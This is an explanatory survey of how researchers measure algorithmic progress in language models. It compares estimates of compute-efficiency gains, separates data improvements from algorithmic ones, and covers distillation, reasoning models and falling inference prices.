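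Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which had taken 11 times as much compute and came out seven and a half months earlier. That is equivalent to the training compute needed for a given level of performance falling about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. Scher estimated that this made it roughly ten times as expensive to run on those tests.

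Such trade-offs between training and use are one reason people disagree about the method. Scher counts reasoning as algorithmic progress, like the Transformer, and argues that running costs hardly matter for the most dangerous uses. In one study, a successful cyberattack developed with a language model cost about $24. A critic replied that running costs do matter for the most demanding work models can currently do, so training compute no longer represents the full cost of a capability.

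The lines also rest on very few models. The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less, and Scher agrees that nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. In an even more extreme case from Ho's survey, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. That monthly rate would amount to a 244-million-fold gain if it continued for a year.

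The critic argued that Scher's result depended on two very large models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still considered the method unreliable because its results varied widely with choices that should not matter much. The method is also especially sensitive to errors in compute estimates. The line runs through the models that used the least compute, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on it. In early versions, a few wrong database entries pushed Scher's result to around 200-fold.

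Researchers also disagree about whether to include distilled models, which are small models that learn from the output of larger ones. A distilled model's recorded compute omits the compute used to train the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose main estimate is 6-fold a year, tries to exclude distilled models. Scher includes them, arguing that developers who are catching up will normally be able to learn from existing models.

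Scher accepts that newer models may score well partly because developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. The index also includes tasks that require using software tools, which few developers were training for in 2023. Scher considers this no worse than judging today's models on tasks nobody cares about any more.

The two sides ended up disagreeing more about the method than about the numbers. Scher predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted 13-fold.

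### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. The two can differ greatly because developers who follow have advantages the leader lacks. They can distil the leader's model, copy published methods, and work knowing that the goal is achievable.

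Frontier progress is also harder to measure than catch-up progress, which can be estimated from records of existing models alone. Measuring frontier progress requires extrapolating how last year's methods would perform with this year's compute.

Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest level of capability fell sharply, but that growth in compute drove most progress at the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period they studied. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold. At the frontier, they compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of their last. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. Growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.3, while GPT-4.5's low efficiency for an OpenAI model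 subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, according to an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published the figure. Compute still dominated at the frontier when they excluded models with such estimates.

Catch-up progress is the right measure for some policy questions. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year when it argues that governments would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute, because ever smaller training runs could produce a dangerous model. That argument holds whether the later developer invented a method or copied one. But a catch-up rate of 60-fold a year would probably overstate the leading company's own progress.

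### Counting one invention many times

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes calls the eight-month figure "mostly a weird artifact" of the method. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so an analyst may mistake gains from scaling up an old invention for new progress. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the correct settings for training it, better learning algorithms have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

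A commenter doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would make this mistake, because their data include models of many sizes from after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should show no progress. This would hold with enough data, but later models in the sample tend to be larger, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate. The formula also allows only one slope for all architectures.

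The results are compatible with Byrnes's explanation. Ho and colleagues added a term for the Transformer that reduced the loss by the same percentage at every scale. They calculated that this reduction was equivalent to a 6.6-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 7.2-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of more than 1,000-fold at 10^22 FLOP. If the advantage grows that much with scale, a term of this kind cannot capture it, and the regression may attribute part of the remainder to the passage of time.

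Ho and colleagues also reasoned that if the Transformer had been the one pivotal invention, progress should have slowed after its release, but they found that it sped up slightly. The same pattern would appear, however, if the Transformer's advantage grew as developers scaled up. They tried to settle the question by fitting only the older architectures. This gave a halving time of 8.8 months, but with half the data the result was not statistically significant. In a later survey, Ho accepts that scale dependence explains an important part of measured progress but warns against relying too heavily on one set of small experiments.

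Byrnes also disputes a figure from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2025, Amodei wrote that a 2020 paper by his team had estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68-fold a year, and guessed that the rate had since risen to "maybe ~4x/year". Seven years at that rate would compound to a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that the 4x figure includes work that outsiders already count as growth in compute, such as restoring chip utilisation after a cluster expands.

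New hardware can create a similar overlap. If engineers adapt the training program to a new chip that supports arithmetic with fewer bits per number, the company may count the improvement as algorithmic while an outside analyst counts it as cheaper hardware.

Commenters pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average. Byrnes conceded that the wording says this but still read the passage as implying a total gain of at least 3,000-fold. Others had assumed that Amodei's figure included better training data, which would make it easier to believe, but Byrnes doubts that the wording covers this.

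Another commenter collected published figures for the share of chips' capacity that large training runs use: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers therefore seem to be working hard to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grow, with little net gain. This fits Byrnes's suspicion, since a company that counted each recovery of lost utilisation as progress could report steady gains while utilisation stayed flat. But only Anthropic knows how it arrived at its figure, and Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models.

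The same commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated genuine algorithmic gains, because Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few innovations. Recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many others. One of the paper's authors replied that both their study and Ho and colleagues' regression end in 2023. Byrnes's critique therefore applies more strongly to the historical rate of progress than to the current one.

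### A best guess of tenfold a year

Ho's survey for Epoch AI ends with a personal best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The guess covers all training, including post-training, and counts better data as well as better algorithms. The main estimates behind it follow.

| Study | Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
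| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Lines through the cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide mainly because the data are poor. A model is useful only if the analyst knows its release date, its training compute and its score on a test that other models have taken. Developers often keep the compute secret, especially for post-training, and most benchmarks saturate too quickly to cover a long period. The studies also measure different things. A regression on loss describes how well a typical model predicts text, while a line through the most efficient models describes how well those models perform on current benchmarks.

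OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models to calculate a rate of algorithmic progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

Ho finds the best guess itself hard to reconcile with the designs of actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly rate implies a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar architectures. Ho attributes much of the total to better data and the growing advantage of a few older inventions. In that case, progress could slow if compute stopped growing.

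Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of rate. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an algorithmic rate of 3-fold a year makes effective compute grow about 11-fold a year. Replacing the 3 with Ho's best guess gives about 38-fold. The two ends of Ho's interval give 7.5-fold and 190-fold, which lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 15,000 after three years.

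## Separating better data from better algorithms

Compute equivalent gain counts both cleaner training text and a better optimiser as algorithmic progress, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their regression cannot separate better data from better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) proposes forecasting with three terms (compute, algorithms and data) instead of two.

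Separating data from algorithms matters because the two may stop improving at different times. Developers can pay experts to write training material or filter the web more cleverly, but the web contains a limited amount of text. New algorithms depend on research and on compute for experiments. A forecaster can't tell from a single combined rate which limit will come first.

### The case for data

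Millidge thinks few algorithmic changes in the three years to 2025 had a large effect. The main exception, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, depends on good data. As evidence, Millidge compares Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures are nearly the same, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's larger dataset included a great deal of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

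Spending on data suggests the same conclusion. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written and human-labelled data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from AI companies.

Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence, and neither argument yields a number. Training on a larger dataset also takes more compute, so the Qwen3 comparison mixes the effects of data and compute. The spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute the data saves.

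Other comparisons of released models have the same problem. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to match their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The commenter saw this as a sign of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data held about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the result.

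### Crossing old and new data with old and new models

Millidge suggested testing this directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select text that improves models.

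They trained combinations of these at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, using the same tokenizer and the best split between model size and amount of training text for each combination. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, changing the data from 2019 to 2025 gave a gain of 12.0, and changing the model recipe gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the product of the two gains.

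However, changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold product of the two separate gains. If we count the 2025 data first, it brings a 12-fold gain and the newer recipe adds a factor of 1.25. If we count the recipe first, it brings a 3.7-fold gain and the data adds a factor of 4. On a log scale, the share due to data therefore ranges from about half to nine tenths, depending on the order.

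Patel and Han consider the gains mostly independent, because a model that adds one effect for the data and one for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations of the two. But that figure covers the whole grid, and the gains from the newest data and the newest recipe could still overlap. Each combination also had only one training run.

The larger doubt is whether the result holds at frontier scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier pre-training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 million times the largest budget in the experiment. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was to make such runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across huge clusters, and small runs can't measure this benefit. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters most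 for small models, which have little capacity to spare. Both points suggest that data accounts for a smaller share of the gains at the frontier. But they did not test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, which could raise that share.

The split between data and algorithms matters a lot for forecasts. If the two-thirds share applied to the best guess of tenfold progress a year in Ho's survey for Epoch AI, data would contribute about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms 2.2-fold. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text. But Patel and Han also report Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could easily test which data works best, so data progress might speed up if AI takes over AI research.

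### Why the choice of test decides which dataset wins

Patel and Han used benchmarks because loss cannot rank datasets fairly. A model trained on encyclopedia articles will predict encyclopedia articles better than a model trained on code will, and the reverse is true for code. Testing each model on unseen text from its own dataset is no better, because irreducible loss differs between datasets. Repetitive web boilerplate, for example, is easy to predict, but a model learns very little from it.

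The analyst has to choose a target, and the choice can reverse the ranking of datasets. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, court opinions and code, while OLMES consists mostly of questions in the ordinary English of web pages. A programming test would probably have favoured the Pile.

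The largest comparison of datasets that Gundlach and colleagues discuss is DataComp-LM, by Li and colleagues (2024). Gundlach and colleagues read it as showing that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their new dataset, DCLM-Baseline. This is compatible with Patel and Han's result. Ordinary web collections differed little, and the large improvement came when developers started using trained classifiers to select text.

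Gundlach and colleagues left a gain of up to threefold from better data out of their 3,360-fold total because they considered it too uncertain. Including it would raise the total to as much as about 10,000-fold, but would combine two measures, since the total is based on loss on a fixed text and dataset studies usually measure benchmark scores. Byrnes argues that better training data improves this kind of loss only slightly, so the eight-month halving time, which also comes from loss, may reflect less progress in data than estimates based on benchmarks do.

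Gundlach separately argues that how developers use data matters more than its quality. The evidence comes from Karpathy's replications of GPT-2, which used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Karpathy says OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens. The largest replication matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion, an apparent gain of 3 to 4 times, and the smallest with fewer than 10 billion, an apparent gain of about 10 times.

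But OpenAI had repeated its much smaller dataset many times during training, and had probably not matched the amount of training to each model's size. It could have saved much of that compute without better text, by using more text, repeating it less and balancing model size and training better. Gundlach guesses that text quality alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4, although he finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

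This objection applies less to Patel and Han, who optimised the split for every combination. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP takes about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has 9 billion, so even the oldest dataset needed little or no repetition. Their 12-fold gain probably reflects the text itself, or at least how closely it resembles the test questions.

### The missing compute in distillation

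Distillation can make data look far more efficient than it is if an analyst counts the compute of the small "student" model but not that of its larger "teacher". Suppose a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some benchmark score by training on ordinary text. A second developer trains a teacher of 300 billion parameters with 10^25 FLOP and uses it to generate 200 billion tokens. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total. A student with 20 billion parameters then reaches the same score by training on this text four times, which takes about 10^23 FLOP.

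| Compute counted for the student | Total (FLOP) | Gain over ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 10^23 | 10 |
| Its training and the writing of the text | 2.2 × 10^23 | 4.5 |
| These and a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
| These and all of the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.1 |

Counting a tenth of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total makes sense if the developer uses the teacher for ten such projects. A forecast of frontier progress has to include the teacher's training compute because the teacher must be trained before the student, but a forecast of catch-up progress can leave it out.

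DistilBERT, an early distilled model, shows the same effect. According to Ho's survey for Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The compute equivalent gain appears to be more than 30 if only DistilBERT's own training is counted. If BERT's training is included, the total is 103% of BERT's compute for a slightly weaker model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that extra compute from distillation and synthetic data may heavily influence its results. But this compute can't explain all of the measured progress. Ho notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

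A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that distillation should bring only a one-time gain, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a better teacher model produces a better student model of the same size, so students keep improving as long as teachers do. Some of the apparent progress in data therefore comes from growth in the teachers' compute, and would slow if that growth slowed.

The same commenter would count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, since better algorithms produce it. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. A three-term forecast needs a rule for classifying synthetic data. Counting the compute used to generate text in the compute term would remove some of the ambiguity.

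### Data efficiency when text is scarce

Data efficiency is performance per training token. An analyst can measure a gain in data efficiency much like compute equivalent gain, as the factor by which a new method cuts the number of training tokens needed to reach a given performance.

Compute equivalent gain and the gain in data efficiency can differ widely. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that the returns from repeating text diminish after about four passes. Training for four passes over one trillion tokens takes the same compute as training for one pass over four trillion, and should give nearly the same performance. The compute equivalent gain from repeating text is therefore about 1, which means no benefit, but the gain in data efficiency is nearly 4. That gain could matter a great deal to a developer who has run out of text.

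The best filtered text is already scarce. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens from a 240-trillion-token web scrape. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would take about 41 trillion tokens, or about 11 passes through the filtered set. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset can beat a single pass through the source, which is ten times as large. This held at several compute budgets, but only with changes to the training recipe.

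Mohri and colleagues go further and leave compute out of the comparison. They score a dataset by the lowest loss a model can reach with it, given any model size and any number of training steps. Kim and colleagues (2025) compare algorithms in a similar way. Because compute is unlimited in these comparisons, a method that needs ten times the compute to learn slightly more from the same text counts as an improvement, although its compute equivalent gain may be well below 1.

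### Whether data gains last at scale

The most optimistic claim about data is that better selection could make error fall much faster than a power law. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, point out that cutting a model's error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. For a very simple network, they calculated the effect of ranking the training examples by difficulty and keeping only the hardest. The error eventually follows the usual power law if the developer keeps a fixed share of the examples, but it falls exponentially with the number kept if the developer keeps a smaller share as the source dataset grows.

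Image classifiers also beat the power law in experiments, but the method needs an accurate ranking of the examples. In the theory, if the network that ranks the examples is at an angle of 10 degrees to the correct solution, which is a fairly small error, there is no benefit from keeping less than 24% of a large dataset. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, most ranking methods worked poorly, and the best could discard about 20% of the images without loss of accuracy. Training on the remaining 80% for the same number of passes gives a compute equivalent gain of only 1.25. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score individual examples cannot beat the power law when they keep 30% of the data or less.

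The exponential curve also includes only the examples the developer keeps. Someone still has to collect the discarded examples, so the method saves compute but needs an ever larger dataset to select from.

Mohri and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the source is fixed and compute grows. They applied five common filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web. The loosest filter kept half of the text, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept about 2%. They trained models on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, and measured average loss on three other text collections. A model with 15 million parameters had higher loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long training continued. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually had lower loss when trained on the unfiltered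 text than on any filtered version.

Mohri and colleagues added web documents with the words in random order to the training data, in amounts that reached at least four times the size of the original sample. Small models got worse, but a larger model, with 330 million parameters, eventually did better with most of the added amounts than without them, perhaps because the scrambled documents still show which words occur together.

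The largest addition was eight times the size of the sample, and it was the only one that had not proved worthwhile by the time training stopped.

Unfiltered text needed more passes to overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the tokens, when the sample was larger. With a one-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the full 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would overtake the filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times their figure for frontier compute, and compute growing fourfold a year would take about five and a half years to reach it. This timing is very rough, because the full scrape is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample.

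*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) also supports the direction of the effect. It found that for models trained on captioned images, keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best with a small compute budget, but looser filters worked better as the budget grew. Forethought cites the result from Mohri and colleagues as an example of a gain that shrinks as compute increases.

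These findings are compatible with those of Sorscher and colleagues, because how strictly a developer should filter depends on the ratio of available text to compute. Developers should filter more strictly as that ratio rises and less strictly as it falls. If training compute keeps growing several times faster than the web, the ratio will fall.

Data can also change the slope of a scaling curve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering out text on a chosen subject lowered the scaling exponent for that subject, so the models fell further behind those trained on unfiltered data as compute grew. A data gain measured at one compute budget therefore may not hold at another, as with the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

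Whether a data gain grows or shrinks with compute depends on the reference dataset. OpenWebText has enough text for a run of 10^19 FLOP, but a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio would have to repeat it about 4,500 times. Patel and Han expect even the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger budgets, because the Pile is bigger. As budgets grow, stricter filtering should help less and a larger collection should help more.

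## Post-training, inference and price

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on general text, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Estimates of pre-training efficiency exclude post-training and the compute a model uses to answer each question. Analysts have tried to account for both by converting them into training compute or by tracking what an answer costs.

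### Converting prompts and tools into compute

In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues covered tools, prompts, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work into steps), methods for choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. They ran no experiments of their own. For each technique, where they could, they found a small model that used it and outperformed a larger model that didn't. They took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's as a lower bound on the gain.

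Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so its compute equivalent gain on those tests is at least 20. On question answering, the lower bound is only 7. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

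In other cases, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If R times the compute adds s points, a technique that adds d points has a gain of R^(d/s). On one mathematics test, 200 times the compute added 20 points. Training a checking model on feedback about each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points, so its gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

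| Technique | Gain on favourable benchmarks | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Feedback on each reasoning step | About 8 | 0.001% | Unchanged |

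Ho's survey for Epoch AI puts the usual compute equivalent gain from a single technique at 5 to 30. These figures are historical, and were probably too high even for their time, because inventors tend to report the benchmarks that suit their technique. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the step-by-step calculation with newer models, the gain was much smaller. The original comparison used the largest version of PaLM, which was trained on too little text for its size, so scaling up looked less effective than it should have.

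The survey also gives no yearly rate. The main published rate Ho found for post-training as a whole is threefold a year, an informal estimate from Anthropic given without supporting reasoning.

### What the first reasoning models were worth

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its developer has trained it with reinforcement learning to do this well. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its compute equivalent gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* in August 2025.

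One estimate of the compute equivalent gain from reasoning training compares o1 with GPT-4o, assuming that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training added. It uses an S-shaped curve, fitted to OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, that relates training compute to benchmark score. The curve gives the compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1's score, and dividing this by GPT-4o's training compute gives the gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

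Users could turn extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg compared both settings with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They roughly attributed half of the gain to training and half to thinking time. For a tenfold gain, that means a factor of about 3 from each. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the half attributed to training may also come from longer answers.

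The pairings are partly guesswork. Ho and Berg think o3, o1's successor, may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and they treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its predecessor plus reasoning training. The gain varies by task. It was essentially zero on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and very small on one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken.

### When no amount of pre-training would be enough

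A test score can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute only while scores still rise with compute. Suppose an ordinary model scores 50% on a test, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of its score by 1. In one case, the score approaches 100% as compute grows. In the other, ordinary models level off at 75%, and the log-odds are calculated from the score as a share of that ceiling.

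| Reasoning model's score | Gain if ordinary models can reach 100% | Gain if they level off at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 88 |
| 74% | 11 | 4,100 |
| 80% | 24 | None exists |

An analyst with scores from only a few ordinary models, all at 50% or below, would struggle to tell which ceiling is right. But the choice of ceiling changes the gain at a score of 74% by a factor of more than 300, and at 80% it determines whether there is any gain to report.

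The straight-line method has a similar weakness, since the gain R^(d/s) becomes very large when s is small. Davidson and colleagues applied it to Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. When Minerva generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, its gain was 12 on a set of science and mathematics questions and 1,200,000 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge gain may only mean that extra pre-training barely improves scores on that test.

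Even a finite gain can refer to a training run that nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, and that synthetic text would probably change the scaling curve. The measure is also hard to apply to agents that run code or browse the web, because a bare language model can't do their tasks at any size. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, which would give a usable number but leave out the value of having agents at all.

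### One score, two budgets

A reasoning model's performance depends on both its training compute and the compute it uses per answer. A compute equivalent gain describes performance at only one combination of the two.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains an ordinary model and a reasoning model with 10^25 FLOP each. Ten times the training compute adds 10 points to either model's score. Ten times as many tokens per answer adds 10 points for the reasoning model but only 2 for the ordinary one, because the ordinary model can use the extra tokens for little more than generating several answers and choosing the most common one.

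| Tokens per answer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gain over the ordinary model's 500-token answers | Gain at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 45 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 55 | 32 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 44 | 65 | 320 | 130 |

The same invention is equivalent to multiplying training compute by anywhere from 3 to 320, depending on the thinking budget and whether the older model gets the same one, so analysts have to state both. Ho and Berg also estimate larger gains for versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger thinking budgets.

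The developer in the example could also reach 65 points with short answers by training an ordinary model with about 320 times the compute. If both original models have 300 billion parameters, a 50,000-token answer takes 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The larger model would have about 5 trillion parameters and use 5 × 10^15 FLOP for a 500-token answer. The compute saved on answers would offset the extra training compute only after about 130 billion answers. Training the larger model would also take about 100 trillion tokens of text.

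The rate at which training compute can substitute for inference compute is poorly known. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is about half the first, Ord calculates that matching the effect of 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

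The essay calls that figure uncertain because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts have few points. Methods have probably improved since then, and in one set of smaller experiments, a better reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Some tasks have no exchange rate between training and thinking time, because a model without enough reinforcement learning fails at them however long it thinks.

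As methods improve, models need fewer tokens to reach a given score. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled, so the token count alone would overstate the saving.

### The price of a fixed score

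Price at constant quality is the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Tracking it over time avoids the need to convert thinking into training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked it for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of software engineering) and a set of competition mathematics problems modelled on the AIME contest. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price from any provider. They related the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

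Their main estimates include only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. To limit the effect of profit margins, they repeated the analysis for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to hardware costs. Finally, they removed the effect of falling hardware prices.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after hardware |
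|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME problems | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | Too few models | Too few models |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the remaining threefold fall as algorithmic progress in inference.

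The choice of rate for the hardware correction has little effect on the result. The correction is based on a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, but the title of the source cited for it refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a smaller change. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the rise at 49% a year since 2023. For GPQA Diamond, these three rates give 3.2, 3.5 and 3.1 respectively.

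The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the adjusted price fell 1.9-fold a year on the AIME problems and rose slightly on GPQA Diamond. They suggest that many developers pursue goals other than low price, such as speed. The threefold rate therefore describes the models with the lowest price for their performance at each date, not the typical model. The rate also depends on the score, since the unadjusted price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

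Restricting the sample to open-weight models doesn't remove the effect of distillation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes distillation as the main explanation for the threefold fall. If that is right, the price of a given score keeps falling only while someone keeps training better large models.

Other estimates differ mainly in what they hold constant. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracks price per token within tiers of the market and finds that it halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Those are falls of only 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, because buyers in each tier get better models over time. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* holds the benchmark score constant but measures price per token, and finds falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI has since cautioned that this analysis does not account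 for the longer outputs of reasoning models and is unusually sensitive to models trained with the benchmarks in mind. Its newer rough estimate is 5-fold to 10-fold a year, close to the unadjusted estimates in the table.

*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports the fastest price decline among estimates that count the full cost of a task, which implies a 64-fold fall each year. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, GPT-4's score from June 2023 cost about $0.60 a task, and a later open model matched it for $0.0014.

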